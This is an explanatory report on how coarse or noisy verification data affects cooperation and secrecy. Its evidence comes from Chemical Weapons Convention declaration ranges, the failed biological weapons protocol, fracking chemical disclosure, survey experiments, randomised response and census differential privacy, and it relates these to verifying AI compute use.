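The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, so a monitor that reacted only at 20% would have missed most violations. The instrument that the IAEA began operating at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016 measured the enrichment level continuously. Iran disconnected it in June 2022, four years after the United States left the agreement.

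## Industry reporting: what happened when firms could protect trade secrets

A company owns the centrifuges at Capenhurst, and their design is valuable both to competitors and to governments that want a nuclear bomb. In an ordinary factory, most of the secrets inspectors come across matter only to competitors. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret.

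A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention. A trade secret has no expiry date, but competitors may use it if they discover it independently or work it out from the product. It loses its value once it becomes public, and a court can punish whoever leaked it but can't make it secret again.

An inspector's notes can reveal a trade secret even if they contain no formula. In an invented example, the notes record deliveries of 1,900 tonnes of raw material and sales of 2,000 tonnes of product. A competitor who needs 1.2 tonnes of the material per tonne of product learns that some process needs only 0.95, and roughly how far the firm could cut its prices. If the notes give output only as a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, the ratio could be anything from 0.19 to 1.9, and the competitor learns almost nothing.

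A firm that gives inspectors figures without asking for confidentiality can also weaken its legal position, because a court may later decide that it did not make reasonable efforts to protect the figures.

### Production ranges in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the main example of a treaty that regularly sends international inspectors into ordinary commercial factories. The inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have to visit factories because many of the chemicals have both military and civilian uses. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have served as weapons but are also used to make plastics, and triethanolamine is used to make both shampoo and a mustard gas.

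The convention sorts chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons and substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are ones that industry makes in bulk. There are also rules for factories that make other organic chemicals, since someone could convert such a factory to make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* asks for less detail as the risk falls:

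| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that each site declares | Exact total | One of five ranges, from 30–200 tonnes to over 100,000 | One of three ranges, from under 1,000 tonnes to over 10,000 |
| Notice of an inspection | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal time limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | As appropriate | If both sides agree it will help | If both sides agree it will help |
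| Sampling | Required | Optional | Optional |

A plant that makes 11,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical declares "10,000 to 100,000", and could make another 80,000 tonnes without changing its declaration. Inspectors can work with ranges this wide because at Schedule 3 plants they mainly look for signs that someone is making a Schedule 1 chemical, and don't have to account for every tonne. At Schedule 2 plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires exact totals because inspectors must also check that output matches the declaration and that none of it has gone into weapons.

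How precise a declaration has to be therefore depends on the compliance claim. A range for the number of chips in a data centre might be enough if inspectors could test directly for a forbidden kind of computing, but not if they wanted to rule out a hidden training run by accounting for all the chips' working time.

The convention also limits who sees the ranges. If another member asks about a declared Schedule 3 site, the OPCW passes on the owner's name, the address, the main activities and the chemicals, but not the production range.

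Each government must also declare its exact national output of every Schedule 3 chemical, which partly undoes this protection. If only one plant in the country makes a chemical, the national total is that plant's output. If two plants make it, either owner could find the other's output by subtracting its own from the total, provided it saw the total.

The limits on inspections probably reduce detection more than the ranges do. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 sites would reach the cap of 20, so its average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years.

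### Managed access and restricted analysis

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives the inspected state a right to managed access at plants that make other organic chemicals, so it has some control over what inspectors see. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

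The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. When staff grade the sensitivity of what they receive, the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) tells them to consider how badly disclosure could damage a state or a firm, and how much of an advantage it could give someone else.

These rules, like the IAEA's duty to protect industrial secrets, are not a binding limit. The annex also exempts the organisation from liability if its staff leak information.

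The restrictions on chemical analysis are somewhat closer to a limit on precision. Inspectors bring an instrument that sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube. Different compounds take different times to get through. The instrument then breaks up their molecules and measures the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern characteristic of each compound. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors compare these patterns with the organisation's own database, and can normally also use large general libraries.

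In "restricted" mode, inspectors may not use the general libraries. They can identify a chemical weapon or related compound that is in the OPCW database, but a firm's new ingredient appears only as an unidentified pattern. The instrument still records that pattern, and a good chemist might be able to interpret it, so the firm also needs to know what happens to the data. The team divides each sample into eight portions and gives one to the inspected state, which can use it to check the result.

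Inspectors who search only for known compounds may miss a new weapon. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the convention's schedules did not yet include that family of chemicals. Members added it the following year.

### Why the chemical industry supported the convention

Chemical companies did much to shape these rules. During the negotiations, their associations advised governments, and some firms opened their plants for trial inspections. The records of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated the convention, include a national survey of firms that already gave production as ranges of tonnage. Of the firms that replied, 35 made or used Schedule 3 chemicals. In Britain, the convention entered into force after "intensive consultations" with the chemical industry, according to guidance from the responsible ministry, DESNZ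 (2016). The main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it.

This fits the idea that firms will accept inspection if it protects their secrets, but the firms had other reasons too. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose business if their governments stayed out of the treaty, because from 2000 members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members. The industry accepted exact totals for Schedule 2 chemicals, so it did not insist on ranges everywhere. Nobody asked the same firms to accept exact figures for Schedule 3 chemicals with all other terms unchanged, so we don't know how many would have resisted.

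### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States announced that it could not support the draft even with changes. American officials argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and would do little to expose countries that cheated.

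Drug companies had a serious commercial reason to object to inspections. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal what the plant makes, but usually not how to make it cheaply. A few living cells from a drug company's fermenter can be enough to grow its production strain, much as a copy of the weights file is enough to reproduce an entire AI model. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine visits but was willing to accept investigations of a specific suspicion.

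The other causes Daley lists, biodefence and export controls, would have remained even if every company's secrets had been safe. Governments did not want to reveal which diseases their armies could not yet defend against. Several developing countries wanted richer members to relax their controls on exports of biological equipment, and this demand was unrelated to how much inspectors could see.

The draft offered fairly coarse checks. The host would have controlled access during routine visits, and companies could have protected their secrets much as chemical firms do. Washington still thought the visits would reveal too much, and it also doubted they would catch anyone, because a facility can grow a dangerous microbe in days and then clean the equipment. If Washington was right on both counts, Coe and Vaynman's two bounds had crossed, and an even coarser check would not have helped.

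It is hard to tell how much the commercial objection mattered, because a new administration that was more sceptical of arms control treaties had taken office six months earlier. The contrast with the chemical convention can't isolate the effect of precision, because the two treaties also differed in technology, industry, year and politics.

### Listing ingredients without naming the product

A registry of drilling chemicals in the United States allows a better comparison, because the same industry used a more precise and a less precise form at the same time. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to release oil or gas from rock. People who live nearby want to know whether the chemicals could reach their drinking water. Since 2011, well operators have reported the ingredients to the registry, FracFocus, at first voluntarily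 and later because many states required it. They can mark an ingredient as a trade secret and withhold its name.

Operators buy many of the chemicals as branded mixtures. One product from the oil-services company Halliburton, for example, protects pipes from corrosion and contains methanol, isopropanol and other chemicals. On the traditional form, an operator lists each product with its ingredients. Under what the industry calls the systems approach, the operator lists all the products and, separately, all the ingredients. The public can still see that methanol went into the well, but competitors can't see from the form which product contained it.

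A US Department of Energy task force (2014) favoured disclosing all known ingredients, with few if any exceptions, and saw these unlinked lists as a way to do it. According to the task force's figures, quoted by the Fulbright Fracking Blog (2014), 84% of wells had at least one trade secret exemption, and companies claimed one for 16% of ingredient entries.

Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, analysed 96,449 forms from March 2011 to April 2015. The forms contained nearly two million ingredient records, according to Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*. Companies withheld 16.5% of the ingredients, compared with 11% in an earlier government analysis. The withholding rate was about a quarter as high when companies listed ingredients without linking them to specific products.

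If the form caused that difference, the difference is strong evidence that parties disclose more when a check is less precise. But the companies chose which form to use. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found that unlinked lists made up only 1,036 of 73,899 forms in the version of the registry in use until 2016. Baker Hughes, a large supplier, adopted the method as part of a public campaign to disclose more. A company that has decided to be open may pick the form that makes openness easiest, in which case its low rate of withholding is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do. The wells may also have differed in location, date and the chemicals they needed.

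### After the form became the default

In 2016, FracFocus made unlinked lists the default, though operators could still choose the traditional form. The share of forms with unlinked lists rose from about 1% to 56%, so many companies that had shown no interest in the method began to use it. Trickey and colleagues compared the share of forms that withheld at least one ingredient:

| Period | Traditional forms | Unlinked lists |
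|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 91% | 56% |
| July–September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October–December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The advantage of the unlinked lists shrank as soon as they became the default and disappeared within about two and a half years. This suggests that much of the early difference came from the kind of company that volunteered.

Trickey and colleagues also followed operators that had never used unlinked lists before the change. Among the 33 that switched completely, the share of forms with a withheld ingredient fell from 92% to 78%. Among the 50 that kept the traditional form, it fell from 98% to 95%, perhaps because the new version of the website warned users about invalid entries. The drop was therefore 11 percentage points larger among the operators that switched. The form could explain this difference, but so could the fact that these operators chose to switch.

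The two studies measure different things, so the later result may look worse for unlinked lists than it is. Trickey and colleagues count a form as withholding whether it conceals one ingredient or thirty. They chose this measure because a single withheld entry can stand for a mixture of several chemicals. Suppose a form has 20 ingredients and the operator withholds each with a probability of 16.5%, independently of the others. About 97% of such forms would have at least one ingredient withheld. If the probability fell by three quarters, 57% still would. A large drop in the share of ingredients withheld can therefore produce a much smaller drop in the share of forms with any withholding. Even so, the form-level gap had closed by the end of 2018, so the early finding would hold only if counting ingredients revealed a considerable difference.

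Unlinked lists may also protect recipes less well than they seem to. If one well uses all the same products as another plus one more, a competitor can compare the two lists, and any ingredient that appears only at the first well probably comes from the extra product. The more forms companies file, the more such pairs a competitor can find. Discovering an ingredient that nobody else in the industry uses is also valuable, even if the competitor doesn't know which product contains it. A supplier with a real secret might therefore have withheld it on either form.

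Virginia and California were the only states where every form in the later version used unlinked lists. In Virginia, 139 of 281 forms withheld an ingredient, but none of California's 370 did. California had started its own reporting system in 2016, which required companies to disclose every ingredient to the state, even those they considered trade secrets. Two states are too few to separate the effect of this requirement from other differences between them, but California's record suggests that unlinked lists work better when companies are also required to list every ingredient.

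FracFocus differs from an arms inspection because its readers include competitors as well as regulators. A company that refuses to publish an ingredient might show it to an inspector who has a duty of confidentiality. AI developers who resist publishing lists of their training data might likewise accept a private check. The registry is therefore better evidence of firms' willingness to publish than of their willingness to undergo inspection.

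### Do secrecy claims hide things that are not secret?

Critics of ranges and exemptions argue that firms will use them to hide embarrassing information. The FracFocus data offer some support for this. Underhill and colleagues found that the share of forms with at least one secrecy claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. The law gave companies a lot of discretion over what to call a secret, and few states checked their claims.

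Some of these claims seem to protect nothing. Companies marked a chemical's official identification number as proprietary but wrote a specific name, such as ethylene glycol or 1,4-dioxane, in the ingredient box. Either the name was wrong or the company revealed what it had claimed was secret. This looks more like habit or carelessness than a plan to deceive, but it shows that a secrecy claim is weak evidence of a real secret.

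The total weight of the secret ingredients rose from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. The increase is less worrying than it sounds because companies used much more fluid per well and more often claimed secrecy for the sand or ceramic grains that hold the cracks open.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Strategic Reporting and the Effects of Water Use in Hydraulic Fracturing* gives better evidence of deliberate concealment. It compares Texas wells inside and outside districts that protect groundwater. Operators inside these districts were 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to leave out key details of their water use and report only the minimum, especially for wells that used a lot of water. The effect is small but consistent with companies disclosing less where the details could cause them trouble.

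Other gaps in reporting occur because companies lack the information. In *House Bill 22-1348* (2022), the Colorado General Assembly blamed incomplete reports partly on secrecy claims, but also on operators and suppliers who often did not know what was in the products they used. A less precise form can't help a company report something its supplier never told it. A data centre owner who rents out chips may similarly not know what computing jobs a customer is running.

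Colorado tried to fix this by requiring the suppliers to report. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2022) made them disclose ingredients even if they believed these were trade secrets. They could still keep their recipes secret, because the state would publish only a combined, unlinked list of chemicals for each well.

In *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado*, a report for environmental and health groups, Horwitt (2025) found that by May 2025 the state's website had chemical lists for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells. Of the 31 companies operating the wells, 20 had no lists there. The state agency was partly to blame, since it published nothing until nine months after the first deadline, but it also said that a number of companies had not complied.

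Trade secrecy can't explain all of this. The wells with lists were on 44 sites, and at every site the state's list omitted at least one chemical that the operator had already named on FracFocus. Those chemicals were no longer secret, so their omission points to poor administration or weak enforcement.

In 2012, more than a third of Colorado's FracFocus reports were late. The share soon dropped to 5% after regulators announced in mid-2013 that they would start enforcing the deadline. In Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, Konschnik said that this correlation did not prove the cause, but she called the drop "a pretty strong reaction to that signal".

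## Survey experiments and official statistics: does less precise data raise cooperation?

Drilling companies chose which FracFocus form to fill in, so their reports cannot show how much the form itself changed their behaviour. Survey researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different promises, questions or levels of noise and counting who answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance or the respondents' own characteristics. Researchers have run such experiments for decades because people asked about income, sex or crime often refuse to answer or lie. Surveys, like inspections, depend on people being honest as well as agreeing to take part.

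### Promises of confidentiality

In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer, Von Thurn and Miller pooled the results of earlier experiments to test whether stronger promises of confidentiality make people more likely to respond. They found no general effect, but stronger promises increased response when the questions were sensitive. This increase was small but statistically significant, and it held up after they controlled for other differences between the experiments.

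In three German experiments, promises of confidentiality made people less willing to take part. People assumed that researchers would only mention confidentiality if the questions were sensitive.

People may ignore a promise because they don't believe it, so it is useful to know whether they respond to the size of the risk. Couper, Singer and colleagues, in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, tested this with a real survey. In 2008 they posted questionnaires to 8,000 people in the United States, with 20 versions of the cover letter. Some letters put the chance that someone would connect the reader's name with their answers at one in ten, some put it at one in a million, and some did not mention it. Some also listed possible harms, such as a partner finding out about an affair. The table gives the share of people who returned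 the questionnaire:

| Chance of exposure in the letter | Letter lists harms | Letter lists no harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| Not mentioned | – | 28.6% |

Listing harms in the letter reduced the return rate, but when the letter listed none, making the risk 100,000 times larger did not. The topic mattered far more than either, since 41% of people returned a questionnaire about leisure and only 18% returned one about money.

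Couper and colleagues caution that the stated risk might have shown an effect if more people had replied. Many of those who did not reply may never have read the letter. But the researchers' earlier laboratory and online experiments also found that people mostly ignored the stated risk unless they could compare several surveys side by side or the description spelled out the harm. If governments behaved the same way, a verifier would gain little by making a leak less likely and much more by avoiding the sensitive subject.

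### Offering a range to people who won't give a figure

Missing answers have long been a problem in surveys of household wealth. In the 1990s, two large American surveys tried a coarser question. The Health and Retirement Study began with people in their fifties, and its sister survey, AHEAD, covered people aged about 70 and over. If someone would not or could not say what their shares were worth, the interviewer asked whether the shares were worth more than a certain amount. The next question used a higher or lower amount, depending on the answer. After a few questions, the answers placed the value in a range, or "bracket".

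Juster and Smith (1997) concluded in *Improving the Quality of Economic Data* that brackets greatly reduced missing data. Cao, Hill and colleagues (2005) summarise the results in *Enhancing the Quality of Data on Income and Wealth*. In the Health and Retirement Study, 33% of people who owned shares gave no exact value, but after the follow-up questions only 9% had given no information about the value. In AHEAD, the corresponding figures were 45% and 8%.

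The interviewers recorded whether each person had refused to answer or had said "don't know", and most of this gain came from the people who didn't know. Almost 90% of them went on to give at least some bracket information. Among those who had refused, about 40% completed the brackets, and more than half typically gave nothing further. The 40% is the relevant figure for a party with something to protect, and it is still a substantial share of people who had just refused to answer.

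However, the survey did not assign the brackets at random. Everyone who failed to give a figure got the follow-up questions, so there was no comparison group that interviewers pressed for an exact answer instead. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know what pressing would have achieved.

The people who withheld exact figures were also richer. Among business owners who gave an exact value, 8% had a business worth more than $500,000. Among those who gave only a bracket, the share was 19% for those who had first said they didn't know and 22% for those who had first refused. Analysts usually fill a gap in the data with the answer of a similar person who did reply. For the owners who gave only a bracket, this method produced an average of $165,986 when analysts ignored the brackets and $348,600 when they used them. The brackets therefore corrected an error that the exact answers alone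 could not reveal. A verifier who inspects only the laboratories that accept detailed inspections may get a similarly misleading picture of the rest.

The order of the questions matters too. The interviewers asked for an exact figure first and offered a range only to people who didn't give one, so they lost no precision with people willing to be precise. People who used ranges early in the interview tended to give exact answers later, perhaps because they had learned that a rough figure would do. A government's negotiators, by contrast, would probably learn to refuse the first offer if they knew that a refusal brings a milder inspection.

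### Randomised response

Noise can protect an individual answer while still letting the researcher learn about the group. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method that works as follows:

1. The respondent spins a pointer where the interviewer can't see it.
2. The pointer lands on "I have evaded tax" with probability 0.75 and on "I have never evaded tax" with probability 0.25.
3. The respondent says only whether the statement is true.

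Suppose 10% of people have evaded tax and everyone follows the instructions. The share who say "true" is then

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30.

The researcher knows the odds of the pointer and can work backwards, using a general formula that Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, set out for methods of this kind. People who never evaded tax say "true" 25% of the time and evaders say it 75% of the time, so the estimate is

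(0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10.

Nobody has confessed to anything. If a particular person says "true", the probability that this person evaded tax rises from 10% to 25%.

The cost is a less accurate estimate. With *n* respondents, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.30 × 0.70/*n*)/0.50, or 2.9 percentage points for 1,000 people. Suppose the researcher asks directly instead and 40% of evaders deny it. Only 6% of people then admit to evading tax, and the result is about 4 points too low however many people take part. The next table combines this bias with chance error:

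| Number of people | Typical error with the pointer | Typical error when asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 490 | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |

With fewer than about 490 people, the researcher gets a more accurate estimate by asking directly, even though some people will lie. With only ten respondents, the error from the pointer would be 29 percentage points, nearly three times the share that the researcher wants to measure. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a verifier couldn't learn much by giving each company a pointer.

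The noise also has to make people more honest. If 40% of evaders still say they never evaded tax, the noisy survey's estimate is 4 points too low as well, and its total error with 1,000 people is 4.9 points. To beat direct questioning with that sample size, the noisy survey has to reduce the share of evaders who deny it from 40% to below about 29%.

### Do people tell the truth when noise protects them?

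To test whether noise makes people answer more truthfully, researchers need to know the true answers. Most studies only compare two surveys and assume that the one with more confessions is more accurate. An older meta-analysis covered the few studies that could check individual answers, for example against records of arrests or welfare fraud. On average, people gave wrong answers 38% of the time with randomised response and 49% of the time with other methods. Höglinger and Jann note that results varied a lot between studies and that more recent online studies have been less encouraging.

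In their own experiment, the researchers gave American workers recruited online a chance to cheat, and analysed data from 6,152 of them. Each person played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and was later asked whether they had reported the result honestly. In one game, players predicted a die roll in their heads and then said whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but only one prediction in six should have been right, so the researchers could work out from the number of players claiming success that about 25% had cheated. They assigned people at random to answer the honesty question either directly or through one of three versions of randomised response.

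When asked directly, 10% of the cheats admitted cheating. Two of the noisy methods did not do significantly better. A third, the crosswise model, seemed to work. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the two answers are the same. Almost 30% of cheats admitted cheating with this method, and its estimate of the cheating rate, a little over 15%, was closer to the truth than any other method's.

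But by the same calculation, about 11% of the people who had not cheated also "admitted" cheating, presumably because they misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Honest players made up three quarters of the group, so they contributed about 8 percentage points to the estimate, and the real cheats contributed about 7.5. The estimate improved largely because it counted honest players as cheats. In the other game, where the computer could record each roll, only about 5% cheated, and about 70% of those admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model overestimated the cheating rate in that game by about 8 points.

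Noise can also make honest people less cooperative. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments for *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, and in several of them randomised response produced fewer admissions than direct questioning. They found that people worried others would take an innocent answer as a confession. Many versions of the technique require people to say "yes" whatever the truth is if a coin or die lands a certain way, and an innocent person may not want to. An AI company that has followed the rules might object to noise in its records for the same reason.

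### Differential privacy and repeated answers

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much protection noise gives. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let *A* be a procedure that computes a result from a database and adds noise. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

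Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

When ε is close to zero, the result is almost equally likely whether or not the database contains a particular person's data, so it reveals very little about that person. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds even against someone with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how the system works.

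Warner's pointer fits this definition. An evader is three times as likely as anyone else to say "true", so *e*^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.10. Seeing the answer can change someone's estimate of the odds that the respondent is an evader by at most a factor of three.

It also matters who adds the noise. With the pointer, respondents add it themselves before anyone sees their answers, which computer scientists call the local model. In the central model, an organisation collects exact answers and adds noise only to what it publishes, so respondents have to trust the organisation. The local model can be a binding limit on precision if people can check the device that adds the noise.

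The values of ε add up over repeated answers. If someone answers ten times, with ε = 1.10 and a fresh spin each time, the total is 11. If all ten answers concern the same fact, each "true" multiplies the odds that the person evaded tax by three, and each "false" divides them by three. Starting from a probability of 10%, seven "true" answers out of ten raise it to 90%, and eight raise it to 99%. A device can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it, but only as long as the fact doesn't change.

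Privacy loss also adds up across different questions. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, asked people to share a list showing which of 200 websites they had visited. A program would supposedly reverse a quarter of the entries at random, which gives each entry the same protection as Warner's pointer. For the whole list, ε comes to 220. If two people's histories differed on all 200 websites, anyone who knew both histories could tell with near certainty which of the two a list came from, despite its 50 or so wrong entries.

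Differential privacy systems usually set a "privacy budget", a limit on total privacy loss (ε) after which the system stops answering queries. This formalizes the idea of limiting the number of readings. In repeated checks on AI workloads, the verifier could use up the budget before a new suspicion arose.

### Reconstructing census records from published tables

Totals and averages in official statistics can leak information about individuals even when the statistics office publishes no individual records. For example, a city block might have three residents, two of them women and two of them white. The census office publishes an average age of 44 for all three residents, 51 for the women and 19 for the white residents.

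The three averages reveal the age, sex and race of everyone on the block. The ages of all three residents add up to 132 and those of the two female residents to 102, so the man is 30. The ages of the two white residents add up to 38 rather than 102, so they can't both be female. One is therefore the man, and the other is a girl of 8. The third resident is a woman of 94 who is not white.

The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 census, for which it had published billions of figures about some 309 million people. Its staff treated a selection of the tables as a set of equations and solved them for each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The reconstructed records matched the real ones exactly for 46% of the population, or 71% if the age could be off by one year. The staff then matched the reconstructed records to commercial databases containing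 names and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

In 2010 the Census Bureau protected people's privacy mainly by swapping some households between areas, and it kept the details of the swapping secret. For the 2020 census it switched to differential privacy in the central model. It added noise to most figures for smaller areas but kept state population totals exact, because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

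### The dispute over noise in the 2020 census

The Bureau argued that it had no lawful alternative. Federal law forbids it from publishing data that identify a person, and computers had become fast enough to undo the old protection. Differential privacy also let it publish its method in full, so outsiders could check the protection and account for the noise in their own calculations.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota replied that the Bureau had not compared its results with guesswork. A large block is likely to include someone of almost any age and sex, so a made-up record will often match a real one. In their simulation, chance explained most of the matches. They also considered the threat unproven because an outsider, unlike the Bureau, could not check which reconstructed records were right.

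Bureau researchers later answered this objection with a stronger test, showing that an attacker could use the published tables alone to prove that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, which contained 97 million people. The Minnesota critique is therefore much weaker against the new result, at least for those blocks.

The other main objection was that the noise would make the data less useful to the people who rely on it. Researchers at Harvard found that an early version of the noise could make it hard to draw electoral districts of equal population and could distort counts of racial groups in small areas. Towns, tribes and school planners worried about figures for places with a few hundred residents, where an error of ten people matters. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court refused to block it.

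After these complaints, the Bureau added less noise. Its final version used an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting figures on people, with a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. In the worst case, a value this high allows the published figures to change the odds that a claim about a person is true by a factor of about 28 million. Critics could reasonably question how much protection such a guarantee gave. The noise still prevented the reconstruction attack from working in the Bureau's own tests, so the worst case greatly overstates the practical risk. But the reassurance then came mainly from those tests rather than from the formal limit.

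The noise probably persuaded few people to take part. Households are legally required to answer, and probably few of them had heard of differential privacy. In 2020, 67.0% of households answered the census without a visit from an interviewer, compared with 66.5% in 2010. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the noise, because the 2020 census also offered an online form and took place during a pandemic. The Bureau gave up precision to meet a legal duty, not to win cooperation.

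### Does differential privacy make people more willing to share?

Several experiments have directly tested whether less precise data raises cooperation. In *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine that someone had requested their salary or medical records. One group read nothing about privacy. Each of the others read one of six descriptions of differential privacy, based on those that companies, journalists and academics use. None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share.

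People did care about leaks, though. In a companion survey, Cummings and colleagues told participants how likely particular leaks were. Among those who worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high when they read that there was no risk as when they read that the risk was high. That would raise a 50% rate of sharing to about 75%. Reading that the risk was low nearly doubled the odds compared with high risk. But among people who worried that the organisation would pass their data to the police or to another organisation, only "no risk" increased sharing, and a low risk was no better than a high one. If governments think about deliberate spying as this second group did, making a check leak less without stopping the leaks entirely will win little cooperation.

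Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, found a more positive result with a fictional health app. In the first experiment, a description of differential privacy didn't increase sharing overall, but it did increase sharing of sensitive details such as drug use and income. They excluded anyone who failed a question about the description, so the remaining participants had paid more attention and the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. This could explain why Cummings and colleagues, who kept all participants, found no effect.

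Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether people value a binding limit. Some participants read that their privacy would depend on trusting the company and its server, as in the central model. They chose to withhold their data on 13.6% of questions. Others read that their privacy would not depend on this trust, as in the local model, and they chose to withhold on about 11%. People therefore slightly preferred protection that didn't depend on trust. When the descriptions explained the techniques without their consequences, participants didn't recognise that the local model was safer.

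Xiong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bullek and others in which people could choose how much noise to add to a very sensitive answer. Three quarters chose the most noise, but 20% chose the least, mostly saying they wanted to answer truthfully. In *To share or not to share* (2023), 311 people decided whether to hand over sensitive texts at different levels of risk. A majority agreed at an ε of 1.12, almost exactly the protection Warner's pointer gives in the example above. People can evidently respond to the amount of noise when someone shows them what it means.

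In practice they rarely get the chance. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) points out that the values of ε vary widely between real systems and that companies often mention them only in technical documents. Apple did not publish its values at first, and researchers who worked them out from the software found much weaker protection than academics usually consider reasonable.

Most of these decisions were hypothetical, but in the experiment by Smart and colleagues, people believed they were about to share their browsing history. Most had already decided before they read about the protection, and fewer than a quarter changed their minds afterwards. Many said they trusted or distrusted the researchers, or that they had nothing to hide.

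Trust in the recipient also explains much of the variation between studies. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, Wang and Dubey (2024) asked 494 Americans whether they would donate medical records for research. When the recipient was a non-profit, 89% were willing even if privacy wasn't mentioned, so guarantees could add little. When it was a company, guarantees raised people's expectations of privacy from 50% to about the level for non-profits, and people with higher expectations were more willing to donate. Telling people that they or experts could audit the system made little difference, except when the audit checked that a company used the data only for the agreed purpose.

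In an experiment with 1,250 Americans, *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) found that a tool that removed sensitive material beforehand did not significantly affect willingness to sell data from the social network X. More than 62% of participants were willing to sell.

Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, invited 205 Swiss residents to donate their conversations with a chatbot about upcoming referendums. Neither a clear label about the data nor a set of detailed controls increased donations, but 91.7% of people donated, which left little room for an increase. Participants who had the controls used them to restrict what researchers could do with the data. The researchers didn't need to offer these limits to get cooperation, and doing so left them with less usable data.

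### From individuals to states and firms

Most of the experiments that found no effect involved people who already trusted the recipient or had little to lose. A data-centre owner facing inspectors from a rival country deeply distrusts them and has valuable secrets. The results for companies in Wang and Dubey's experiment suggest that guarantees matter more in such cases, so the surveys may understate how much a coarse check could increase cooperation between states.

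Governments would also study the risk more carefully than survey respondents do. People who glance at a letter may not take in the difference between a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-million risk, but an intelligence agency can hire engineers to measure what a check reveals. This could make participation more sensitive to precision, but it would also make a government harder to persuade, because its engineers would look for leaks that the other side had not mentioned.

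Refusals also do more harm in inspections than in surveys. A survey loses little when one person in a thousand refuses to answer, and nobody suspects that person of anything. But if one of two rival states refuses an inspection, there is no agreement, and the other state may take the refusal as a sign of cheating. States can also refuse in order to get better terms, which survey respondents have little reason to do.

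Differential privacy poses a further problem for verification because it is designed to hide whether any single record is in the data. If that record is "this company carried out a forbidden training run", the guarantee hides what the verifier needs to know. It can help only if the protected records are much smaller than the violation. Suppose a data centre reports noisy totals that protect each computing job with an ε of 0.01. Adding or removing one job then changes the probability of any result by at most about 1%. Adding or removing a forbidden run of 1,000 jobs can change it by a factor of up to *e*^10, or about 22,000, so the noise need not hide the run.

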